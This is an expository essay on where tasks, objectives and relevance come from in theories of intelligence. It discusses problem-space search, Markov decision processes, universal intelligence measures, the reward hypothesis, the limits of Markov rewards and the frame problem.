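# Where tasks come from: the origin of objectives and relevance in theories of intelligence

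## What does it mean for a theory of intelligence to take its tasks as given?

Researchers usually define intelligence as success at something. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, collects several such definitions. For James Albus, intelligence is the ability to select actions that make achieving goals more likely in an uncertain environment. For Ben Goertzel, it is the achievement of complex goals in complex environments, and for Ray Kurzweil, the optimal use of limited resources to achieve goals. The definitions differ on environments and resources, but all of them presuppose goals. A chess program's play counts as good because somebody decided that checkmate wins the game. A hungry rat does well in a maze if it reaches the food. The experimenter chose the maze but not the hunger, and a theory of maze learning can be complete without explaining where the hunger came from.

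A theory of intelligence that takes its tasks as given explains what a system does once somebody has specified a task. This is not a flaw in itself, since an astronomer who computes an orbit also starts from a position and a velocity that do not follow from the laws of motion. But people and other animals seem to have concerns that no experimenter gave them, and such a theory leaves those concerns unexplained. Work on the origin of tasks, scattered across artificial intelligence, cognitive science, theoretical biology and philosophy, tries to explain them.

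A *task* is a situation together with a standard that makes some outcomes count as success or failure. Thórisson and Bieger (2015) similarly define a task as turning a state of the world into a goal state or maintaining a goal state. The second half of their definition covers jobs that never end, such as holding a room at 21 °C. An *objective* is the standard alone, whether expressed as a goal, a preference ordering or a quantity to maximise. One situation can go with many objectives. A sink full of dirty dishes presents one task to a person who wants a clean kitchen and a different one to a photographer who wants a picture of neglect, but it presents no task without a standard.

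A feature of a situation is *relevant* if it bears on what the system is trying to do. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of someone planning a drive through a familiar town. The driver may know every bike path but leaves them out of the plan, because cars cannot use them and including them would not change the route. If the driver decides to cycle instead, the paths matter, so relevance varies with the objective. A harder question is whether having an objective is enough to determine what is relevant. The frame problem (how can a reasoner ignore the irrelevant without first examining it?) is part of this question.

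Tasks are central to the field, yet Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) still had to call for a general theory of them in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*. The field does have standard formats for writing tasks down, and two of these show exactly where the objective enters.

### Newell and Simon's problem format

In the mid-1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began programming computers to solve problems. In their format, a problem has an initial state, a goal state and a set of operators, which are permitted steps from one state to another. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the initial state is a pyramid of discs on one of three spindles, and the goal state is the same pyramid on another spindle. The operators are the legal moves, which shift one disc at a time and never place a disc on a smaller one. Four discs allow 81 arrangements, and a solution is a path through some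 of them. Newell and Simon's *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) gives a more abstract version, in which stating a problem means specifying a test that any solution must pass and a generator that produces candidates. In chess, the test is checkmate, and the rules of movement generate the candidates.

The test is the objective, and it comes from whoever states the problem. A good deal of relevance comes from the same source. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists what the General Problem Solver, the best known of the early programs, requires before it can start:

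- a description of the solution, or a test for it
- terms for describing states
- operators, with the conditions under which each applies
- a set of differences between states, with tests to detect them
- a table that connects each difference with the operators relevant to reducing it

Suppose the problem is to solve AX + B = CX + D for X, so the final expression must have the form X = E. One difference between the equation and that form is the CX on the right, which can be removed by subtracting CX from both sides. The program's table would pair that difference with that operator. The program then works out for itself which steps to take and in what order, but it does not work out that subtraction is relevant to the problem or that X is worth finding.

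*Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's survey of their theory as it stood in 1970, distinguishes the task environment, an all-knowing observer's description of the problem, from the problem space, the solver's own representation of it. Critics had complained that the theory explains behaviour only after someone has postulated a problem space. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, for instance, the solver must replace letters with digits so that the sum is correct. A full explanation would include how the solver realises that arithmetic is relevant, or thinks of starting with the most constrained column. Simon and Newell admit that they have only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers to such questions.

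Their own example of a tennis tournament shows how much a problem's difficulty depends on its representation. A club has 109 entrants and wants to know the smallest number of matches that will produce a winner. Searching all possible trees of pairings is infeasible. But every match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 must be eliminated, so the answer is 108 however the club arranges the pairings.

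Simon and Newell reject a stronger form of the complaint, that the real problem solving is over once a person has a problem space. They reply that the second puzzle of a given kind would then be trivial for anyone who had solved the first, and their subjects did not find it trivial. This seems right, but it defends the theory as an account of search, and neither the reply nor the complaint addresses where the task comes from. Both ways of looking at the tournament serve the same objective, finding the minimum number of matches, which is given in the puzzle. A full explanation of how people construct problem spaces would show where much of relevance comes from, but it would still start from a question someone had already asked.

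Simon's 1973 paper comes closer to addressing the objective itself. He argues that most problems the world presents are ill structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a problem solver. An architect designing an original house, for example, starts with no definite criterion for judging a proposal and develops one as new considerations emerge during the work. But the task of designing a house was set before that work began.

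### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical feedback, has a different standard format, the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action) and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

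A *policy*, written π, is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. The *value* of a state s under a policy is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy, with later rewards usually counted for less:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts nine tenths as much if it arrives one step later.

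A cleaning robot with three battery states makes a small example. To keep the arithmetic short, every action has a certain outcome.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Clean | Low | 1 |
| Low | Clean | Flat | 1 |
| Low | Go to charger | Full | 0 |
| Flat | None possible | Flat | 0 |

The robot has a choice only when its battery is low. Under the policy "go to the charger", V(Full) = 1 + γV(Low) and V(Low) = γV(Full), which gives V(Full) = 1/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, the full state is worth about 5.26 and the low state about 4.74. Under the policy "keep cleaning", a robot with a low battery collects one more reward and then stops for good, so the low state is worth 1 and the full state 1.9. Charging is the better policy because both states are worth more under it.

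That result depends on the discount factor and the rewards. With γ = 0.5, the low state is worth about 0.67 if the robot goes to the charger and 1 if it keeps cleaning, so the best policy is to run the battery flat. Recharging becomes the better choice when γ rises above about 0.62. If γ is 0.9 again but the flat state gives a reward of 1 at every step, being flat is worth 10, and the best policy is to get there and stay there. The method of calculation is the same in every case and does not itself favour a charged battery over a dead one.

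The example simplifies a well-known one from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. Their robot collects cans. It can search for a can, wait for someone to bring one or go home to recharge, and it needs rescuing if its power runs out during a search. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* lets users change the rewards and transition probabilities. With the basic settings, the robot does best to recharge when its battery is low. If the reward for a rescue is set to zero, searching and recharging are equally good. If one transition probability is changed to 0.9 instead, searching is best at either energy level. Changing the reward alters the robot's objective, while changing the probability alters only the facts about its world, but someone who saw the robot drive past its charger could not tell which had changed.

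Abel and Ho write that reinforcement learning usually characterises a task as a Markov decision process, in which the reward function represents the agent's goal, and that work on goals typically treats them as fixed. The reward hypothesis turns this way of modelling goals into a general thesis by identifying goals with maximising accumulated reward.

### A robot and a bacterium

When the cleaning robot's charge falls below a threshold as it cleans an apartment, it stops and drives to the charger in the hall. If someone puts a chair in its way, it goes around. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a new and more or less random direction. In water where the concentration of sugar rises in one direction, its receptors and the chemistry behind them respond to change over the last few seconds, and the cell tumbles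 less often when the concentration has been rising. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and on average the bacterium climbs the gradient.

The robot and the bacterium both approach something that keeps them going, and both make up for disturbances. For the robot, we can also say what would count as failure and why. On Molina's account, the user defines the task, and the system's specification includes an external criterion for measuring performance. A robot that lies flat in the hallway has failed because its maker wanted clean floors, and the maker could have wanted something else. Nobody wrote a specification for the bacterium, which may starve if it swims the wrong way. This leaves open whether starving is a failure *for the bacterium* or just an event that biologists find it convenient to describe as one.

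### Three answers

Some hold that tasks are *given*, meaning that someone or something outside the system sets the standard for success. A user names a destination, an engineer writes a reward function, or an experimenter sets a puzzle. The system contributes competence, perhaps a great deal, but doesn't decide what counts as success. This is the natural reading of both formats above, and engineers have good reason to like it because they build systems to serve other people's purposes. A defender of this view must either find an outside source for the bacterium's task, most obviously natural selection, or deny that the bacterium has a task at all.

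Others hold that tasks are *learned*, in a broad sense that includes invention. An agent acquires new objectives by adopting them from other agents, by coming to value what was once only a means, or by setting itself challenges. A child who decides to cross the room without stepping on the cracks has invented a task. Researchers try to reproduce this in machines with *intrinsic motivation*, a drive such as curiosity that is defined by the agent's own learning or capacities rather than by an external result.

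A tradition with roots in biology holds that a system's organisation *constitutes* its tasks. A bacterium has to keep taking in material and energy and rebuilding its own parts, or it soon ceases to exist. On this view, that need already makes some outcomes good for the bacterium and others bad, and sugar is relevant to it because of how it is organised. The standard does not have to be learned or added from outside. The robot's frame and motors, by contrast, stay intact whether or not the robot reaches the charger.

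### Three questions

People who defend these answers are sometimes answering different questions. One question is what *caused* a system to have an objective. The answer is historical and may mention an engineer, a training process, an upbringing or the survival of ancestors. Another is what makes an objective the system's *own*, so that the system itself has something at stake, and not just its maker or user. A third is whether *describing* the system in terms of objectives is the best way for an observer to predict and explain what it does.

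The cause of an objective does not determine whose it is. A woman whose parents pushed her into medicine may care about her patients as deeply as any doctor, and the objective is then her own despite its outside cause. If a fault in the robot's memory makes it circle the kitchen table all night, the cause is internal, but few would call circling the robot's own objective. Describing a system as having a goal also does not show that the goal is its own. Molina assigns a thermostat the maintenance goal of keeping the temperature within an interval. This is a handy way to say what a thermostat does, and an engineer can use it without believing that the temperature matters to the thermostat.

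Evidence on one question may therefore not help answer the others. A complete evolutionary history of the bacterium's swimming would answer the question of cause, but someone could accept it and still doubt that the sugar matters to the bacterium.

### Original and derived goals

Intelligent systems often generate goals, but this does not by itself settle whether they give themselves tasks. Molina gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects a critically low battery and generates the goal of going to a charging station. Molina calls such goals internal and those that come from the user's requests external.

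Pei Wang's distinction between original and derivative goals shows how a theory can explain some goals while taking others as given. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls a goal original if it is imposed on the system, and derivative if the system produces it from other goals. In NARS, the reasoning system that Wang designed, every task that arrives as input is original and every task that the system derives is derivative. In humans and other animals, innate drives count as original and all other motives as derivative. The system derives goal B from goal A because it believes that achieving B will, to some extent, lead to A. Since goals can conflict, NARS does not act on each new goal at once. It first uses the goal to adjust a number that measures how desirable the corresponding event is in light of all the goals considered so far, and it pursues only events that score high enough.

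Every derived goal therefore comes from an earlier goal, and tracing the chain back leads to goals that the system did not derive. The robot derives "go to the charger" from "keep cleaning" and a belief about batteries, but "keep cleaning" comes from its maker. Derivation explains what causes the later goals but not what causes the earliest ones. It also doesn't settle ownership, because working out a means to someone else's end does not by itself make that means the robot's own. The question of description applies to derived and underived goals alike, since saying that a system derives one goal from another already describes it as having goals.

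Wang also discusses a case that puts more pressure on this conclusion, in which a derived goal persists after the goal it came from is gone. The system has limited memory and time, so it does not keep checking whether each goal still serves the one it came from. A means can then become an end that no longer helps the original goal, or even obstructs it. Wang calls this "goal alienation", building on what the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy in 1937, and considers it inevitable in any truly intelligent system. He traces the enjoyment of art, music and games to it. A cleaning robot with this kind of system might keep returning to its charger long after its owner had cancelled the cleaning.

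After alienation, a system's goals depend on its experience as well as on what its maker put in, so we can no longer predict what it will do from its original goals alone. But Wang insists that even an alienated goal comes from a parent goal and a parent belief. It is also hard to see how a system could make a goal its own just by losing track of the reason for it. The robot that keeps driving to the charger after the cleaning has ended might have acquired its own objective, or it might only be carrying out an instruction that no longer serves its purpose. The goal was derived in the same way in both cases.

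## What is left unexplained when a task is written as a reward?

Any chain of derived goals begins with goals that the system did not derive. One response is to set aside where those goals came from and look for a theory of intelligence that holds for every objective. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives such a theory in mathematical form, and it is probably the best argument for treating tasks as inputs.

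### A score over all tasks

After comparing many earlier definitions, Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. They allow that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without an objective, but nobody could observe or use its intelligence. So the agent needs a goal and a way to find out what it is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single task, and explaining it in words works badly even with a dog. They instead send the agent a reward at each step. In a narrow sense, the goal is then always to collect as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense it varies, because each environment has its own rule for what earns reward. A dog that always wants treats may have to roll over for one trainer and fetch a ball for another.

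For an agent with policy π, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which carries little weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better. No program can compute K in general, so Υ can define intelligence but can't be used as a test of it.

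Each environment has its own rule for giving reward, so the sum covers an enormous range of objectives. The measure is intended to make results independent of any particular task, so that a theory of intelligence doesn't have to explain where that task came from. But the sum needs weights, and choosing them still involves choosing among tasks.

Two environments are enough to show this. Legg and Hutter describe one with two actions, up and down, which pays only when the agent's action differs from its previous action. Call it Alternate, and add a mirror image, Repeat, which pays only when the action is the same as the previous one. In both, the first chance to earn is worth 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, so a perfect agent collects 1 in total. The Alternator always switches and the Repeater never does. The Learner tosses a coin at the first chance and from then on does whatever it has found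 to pay. Half the time it misses the first 1/2, so it can expect 0.75 in either environment. If these were the only two environments, the scores would be:

| Agent | Reward in Alternate | Reward in Repeat | Score if Alternate takes 3 bits and Repeat 5 | Score if Alternate takes 5 bits and Repeat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternator | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Repeater | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| Learner | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

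A different reference machine can swap the program lengths, which swaps the rankings of the Alternator and the Repeater, although neither they nor the environments have changed. The two environments differ only in what they reward, so the weights rank objectives as well as possible worlds. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. That gives an agent a reason to bet that a simple rule governs its rewards, but it gives no one a reason to care more about alternating than about repeating. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also accepts the link between intelligence and success in decision making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

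Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change the ranking, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. The Learner shows why someone might expect this, since its score is the same in both columns. But it does well only because it can recover from a wrong first move. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers environments where recovery is impossible. Its main subject is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is "up". In one computable environment, going up first makes every later reward 0 ("hell"), and any other first action makes every later reward 1 ("heaven"). If a different reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, the same AIXI scores at most 0.001 on it, while every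 agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter use a similar construction, in which the environment punishes any departure from a chosen policy. With it, they prove that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum for a suitable choice of reference machine. They conclude that the measure is subjective and that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

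Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. One could require that a standard machine be able to simulate the chosen machine with a short program, but someone would then have to choose the standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) contrasts AIXI with sequence prediction, where changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. AIXI can have no such guarantee. There is still some reason to dismiss these machines as unnatural, because nobody would choose a weighting that rates doing nothing as highly intelligent. But we would reject that weighting because we already have views about which tasks are worth doing well.

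### Choosing the range of tasks openly

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes the choice of tasks part of the definition of intelligence. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a chosen scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. If two people with the same background take up a new card game, and one plays well after ten games and the other after two hundred, the first has shown more intelligence even if they end up equally good.

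Chollet argues that no scope is privileged. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two problem-solving methods perform equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. Human abilities fit this pattern. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a page. But when psychologists change only the objective and ask for the longest route, people do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

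The value of one scope over another is therefore "entirely subjective", in Chollet's words, and we might not recognise intelligence in a system whose scope had nothing in common with ours. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for this reason and proposes to measure machines on tasks that matter to humans. A later dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), questions whether everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills. Even if it does, somebody must still supply the scope. Chollet attributes the human scope to evolution, but the definition would work just as well for a list of tasks chosen at random.

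### Which goals fit a reward function

Both measures compare agents across many tasks. A separate question is whether a reward can express every task. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that it can, because it equates all goals and purposes with maximising the expected sum of rewards. In 2021 David Silver and colleagues proposed a related hypothesis about abilities rather than goals, "reward is enough", according to which all the abilities that make up intelligence serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that maximises food, for instance, needs eyes to find nuts and a memory to find them again. Silver's hypothesis would explain the squirrel's memory as a means of getting food, but it would not explain why food is rewarding.

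In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly what a goal must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a preference ordering over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because the world and the agent can both behave randomly, the ordering must also cover gambles, which lead to different histories with different probabilities. They then state five axioms.

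- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good. Someone may be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but may not find them impossible to compare.
- *Transitivity*: if an apple is at least as good as a banana and a banana at least as good as chocolate, then an apple is at least as good as chocolate.
- *Independence*: if an apple is better than a banana, then a coin that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails is better than the same coin with a banana on heads, however someone has weighted the coin.
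- *Continuity*: suppose a taxi passenger would rather arrive in 20 minutes than in 21, and would rather do either than die in a crash. Then some chance of a crash, perhaps a very small one, must make the risky 20-minute ride exactly as good as the safe 21-minute one.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. If cleaning the kitchen is better than cleaning the bathroom, crossing the hall first may shrink the advantage or remove it but cannot reverse it.

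The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that somebody can assign a number u to each history so that better gambles have a higher average. One could then define the reward for a step as the change in u when that step is added, and every goal that satisfies the four axioms would fit the reward hypothesis. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward r and a discount γ exist, each depending only on the current step t, such that

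u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The worth of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of the rest. This has the same form as the value of a state in a Markov decision process, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

The theorem covers many goals, but a designer who writes a reward gives up those that violate its axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the completeness axiom excludes values that some philosophers consider incomparable, such as happiness and justice. The continuity axiom excludes a rule that no gain in speed justifies any risk to life. Whether the goals of living things satisfy the axioms is disputed.

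Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, when a task has several objectives, a single reward can reproduce a designer's ranking of policies only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of those objectives. If a robot earns separate points for the kitchen and the bathroom, and its owner judges it by whichever total is lower, then which room it should clean next depends on the totals so far. A reward based only on the current state and action can't take those totals into account unless the state includes them. Caution about risk creates the same problem. A robot that maximises expected reward will prefer an even chance of 11 points or nothing to a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model a cautious person by making each additional point worth less than the one before, but then the worth of a point depends on how many points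 the robot already has.

How serious these limits are depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always does the same thing in the same state is optimal under some reward. They also require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because engineers can rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment and have to choose among imperfect ones. This seems reasonable for robotics, but someone who cares only about ideal behaviour can require just that the desired policy be optimal, and many of the failures then disappear.

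Bowling and colleagues also distinguish between subjective and objective goals. With a subjective goal, the agent holds the preferences itself and can work out the reward from its own observations. With an objective goal, the preferences belong to a designer, who may see things that the agent cannot. For example, an owner who can see under the sofa can withhold reward because of dust that the robot's sensors miss. "Objective" here means that the goal belongs to someone outside the agent, not that it is valid for everyone. The theorem holds for both kinds of goal.

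This distinction concerns whose observations the preferences are about, which is a separate matter from whether a goal is the system's own. If a manufacturer installs preferences over a robot's sensor readings, the robot has a subjective goal in this sense, but whether the goal is the robot's own is still an open question.

### Always going in the same direction

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a very simple task that the standard kind of reward cannot express. An agent on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. The state is the agent's position, so the reward can depend only on where the agent is and what it does there. To express the task, the reward would have to make all four acceptable policies optimal and every other policy worse, which no reward of this kind can do.

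A smaller version makes the reason easy to see. Suppose a walker turns left or right at one crossing, reaches a second crossing either way, and turns left or right again. The task is to turn the same way both times. Write r₁(L) for the reward for turning left at the first crossing, r₂(R) for turning right at the second, and so on. The four routes are worth:

- left, left: r₁(L) + γr₂(L)
- right, right: r₁(R) + γr₂(R)
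- left, right: r₁(L) + γr₂(R)
- right, left: r₁(R) + γr₂(L)

The values of the two acceptable routes add up to r₁(L) + r₁(R) + γr₂(L) + γr₂(R), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable routes therefore cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. If both acceptable routes are optimal, the unacceptable ones are too.

The walker's task breaks the fifth axiom, which says that an earlier step can shrink a preference but never reverse it. After a left turn, ending with a left is better than ending with a right, but after a right turn it is worse.

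The designer can fix this by adding memory to the state, so that the state at the second crossing includes the direction of the first turn. The reward can then be 1 for turning left after a left or right after a right, and 0 for everything else. This makes the two acceptable routes worth γ each and the other two worth 0. The same approach works on the grid if the state includes the agent's previous move and the designer penalises every change of direction. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and co-authors showed in 2022 how constructing a richer state resolves this kind of counterexample.

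Such failures also occur among randomly chosen tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward that expressed them, and the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports failure when none does, but the designer has to know the environment. Some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments separately, but no single reward expresses them in all of those environments.

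Memory does not help with every counterexample. In another of their cases, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in what it would do in a state the agent never reaches. Suppose two taxis make identical journeys on an empty road, and only one would have braked for a child. An owner might well care about the difference, but the taxis have the same history and so collect the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same outcomes. This assumption is reasonable if goals are about what happens, but it is a decision about what counts as a goal.

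Whether a reward can express a task therefore depends on how the designer describes the situation. A reward can't express "always go the same way" if the state is only a position, but it easily can if the state also includes the last move, even though the grid is the same. The designer could avoid the problem by putting the whole history into every state. But then the agent would never be in the same state twice, and Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable for an agent to learn rewards based on whole histories, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length. A practical description has to leave most things out. The designer keeps the last move because the task is to go straight, and would drop it if the task were to reach a corner. So the designer uses the task to decide what is relevant before the agent starts to learn.

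### Expressing a goal and explaining it

Abel and colleagues use a story about Alice, a designer, and Bob, a learning agent, to separate the question of what a task is from the question of what kind of signal can convey it. They treat reward as an answer to the second question. Alice already has a task in mind when the story starts, and she writes a reward function to get Bob to pursue it. The story would work equally well if she had got the task from her employer, her upbringing or a passing whim.

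The theorem of Bowling and colleagues also starts from a preference ordering and derives a reward function from it. Similarly, a translator can put a will into French perfectly without knowing why the man left his house to his nephew. If someone proved that every human purpose satisfies all five axioms, we would learn a great deal about the form of those purposes but nothing about why people have them.

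Even if preferences come from reward, we can still ask why an agent has this reward function and not another. If people want company because company is rewarding, we still need to explain why they find it rewarding. Legg and Hutter's framework places the reward function in the environment, but this does not answer the question. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) observe in *Open Ended Intelligence* that an environment does not give out rewards; some of its states are more favourable than others relative to the agent's goals. Rain is good for a farmer and bad for a wedding party in the same field. An agent that chose its own rewards would need some basis for choosing, and that basis would also need explaining.

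### In defence of leaving ends alone

David Hume gave the classic argument that reasoning cannot supply our ultimate ends. In his 1751 example, a man who is asked why he exercises says that he wants to stay healthy. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason, because he does not hate it for the sake of anything else. On Hume's view, reason can tell us how to get what we want, and it can correct a desire that rests on a mistake, as when someone wants to drink from a glass that contains petrol, but it cannot produce a desire by itself. If intelligence is skill in reasoning about means, a theory of intelligence is right to take ends as inputs, because intelligence does not supply them.

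Hume's argument is a good reason not to expect a proof that some goal is the rational one to have. But it is about justification, and it leaves open what causes our goals. A man who cannot justify his hatred of pain still has a nervous system that causes it, and Hume himself wrote a good deal about how the passions arise. The argument also does not address what makes a goal the agent's own.

A second defence is that ends have an explanation, but another field should supply it. Economists explain a rise in the price of coffee by a bad harvest and people's liking for coffee, and they leave psychologists to explain the liking. In the same way, biology and psychology could explain what agents want, and the theory of intelligence could explain how they get it. This division has been useful to researchers. Sutton's students and chess programmers use the same mathematics without having to wait for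 a theory of desire.

The division works as long as the two parts can be studied separately. Simon's architect is a difficult case because the same thinking seems to produce both the plan and part of the standard for judging it. A defender can plausibly say that an architect designing a house is only working out what a fixed, vaguer goal requires. This is less plausible for someone who takes up painting at sixty and slowly discovers what kind of painter to be, unless the fixed goal is as general as "live well", which would fit almost anything the person did.

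The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* offers more support for the separation. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant agent might care only about making paperclips. The mathematics of reward fits this well, because swapping high and low rewards turns an agent that maximises reward into one that minimises it, as Leike and Hutter point out. AIXI has a counterpart that minimises expected reward, and a good minimiser is as hard to build as a good maximiser. The counterpart predicts and plans as well as AIXI does but gets the lowest possible score on Legg and Hutter's scale, which looks more like a fault in the scale than a lack of intelligence in the agent.

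If the thesis is true, nobody can work out an agent's goals from its intelligence alone, so the goals need some other explanation. The thesis doesn't provide one, because it is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It also doesn't imply that competence and goals are independent in actual creatures, and they clearly aren't in people who find short routes easily and long ones badly. The thesis allows theorists to study competence without specifying a goal, but they still have to explain where goals come from.

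### Objections to starting with a task

Weinbaum and Veitas reject the division of labour. They argue that defining a goal means defining a problem, and that general intelligence begins earlier, when a problem first takes shape. A theory that starts with an agent, an environment and a goal leaves out the processes that produced them. Making the goal more general does not help. If a universal goal included every particular goal, any action that served one part of it would work against another, so the goal would give the agent no guidance. An agent can act intelligently only from a perspective that favours some outcomes over others, and Weinbaum and Veitas want to know how such a perspective forms.

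Legg and Hutter could fairly reply that they never ask an agent to pursue all goals at once, since it faces one environment at a time and the averaging comes afterwards. But the objection still applies to the averaging. Alternate and Repeat reward opposite behaviour, so ranking the agents that specialise in them requires someone to have already favoured one of the two.

Instead of the standard definition, Weinbaum and Veitas propose *open-ended intelligence*, a process of self-organisation in which agents, their boundaries and their goals gradually become definite. Their examples include babies learning to talk, whose speech is unclear at first, and agents that meet without knowing each other's goals and settle on goals as they interact. A fixed reward function describes such a meeting badly because the agents have no settled preferences at the start for it to represent.

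Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan make a more moderate proposal from within reinforcement learning. They think the field has followed three "dogmas". The first is a focus on modeling environments, which has left researchers with a standard mathematical model of a problem but none of an agent. The second is treating learning as a search for the solution to a task, after which the agent can stop, as when a program trains at backgammon until it can't play any better. The third is the reward hypothesis. They would drop the first two and keep the hypothesis, but state its conditions explicitly and look for other ways to describe goals. Learning would then be continual adaptation, and researchers would need new ways to judge an agent that never arrives at a solution.

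This would remove the assumption that a task has an end, but not the assumption that somebody sets it. An agent can keep adapting forever while pursuing a reward that its designer wrote at the start. The proposal for a standard model of an agent could matter more, because defining an agent may also require a theorist to say whether an agent must have goals.

Open-ended intelligence goes further, but Weinbaum and Veitas partly acknowledge that the fewer assumptions a theory makes, the harder it is to state precisely. It is also unclear why the process should count as intelligence. A river gradually forms a bed with definite banks, and few people would call that intelligent. Weinbaum and Veitas connect intelligence with coordination among interacting elements, which might distinguish a developing child from a river. But if better coordination makes one process more intelligent than another,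 then coordination is a standard of success, and they would have to explain where that standard comes from.

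## Does having a goal settle what is relevant?

A goal can make some things irrelevant, as when a driver heading for the station ignores the bike paths, but an agent needs much more than a goal to settle what is relevant. Researchers in artificial intelligence discovered this when they tried to write down everything a program must know in order to act. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to prove in formal logic that one person can phone another by looking up the number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the phone book. They called this difficulty the *frame problem*.

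### What an action leaves unchanged

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows how the difficulty arises. A program has two axioms about actions:

- after someone paints an object a certain colour, the object has that colour
- after someone moves an object to a certain place, the object is in that place

Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the axioms imply only that it is in the garden, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add two *frame axioms*, which state that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position.

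Suppose there are M actions and N properties, and each action changes just one property. The programmer then needs M axioms for what changes and M × (N − 1) for what stays the same. With 10 actions and 20 properties, that is 10 axioms for what changes and 190 for what stays the same. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, it is 100 and 99,900.

The programmer needs a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. A single axiom such as "whatever is blue stays blue" is too strong, because people sometimes repaint things. Classical logic cannot express this default because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If the programmer later adds that someone moved A into a pot of paint, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that A kept its colour.

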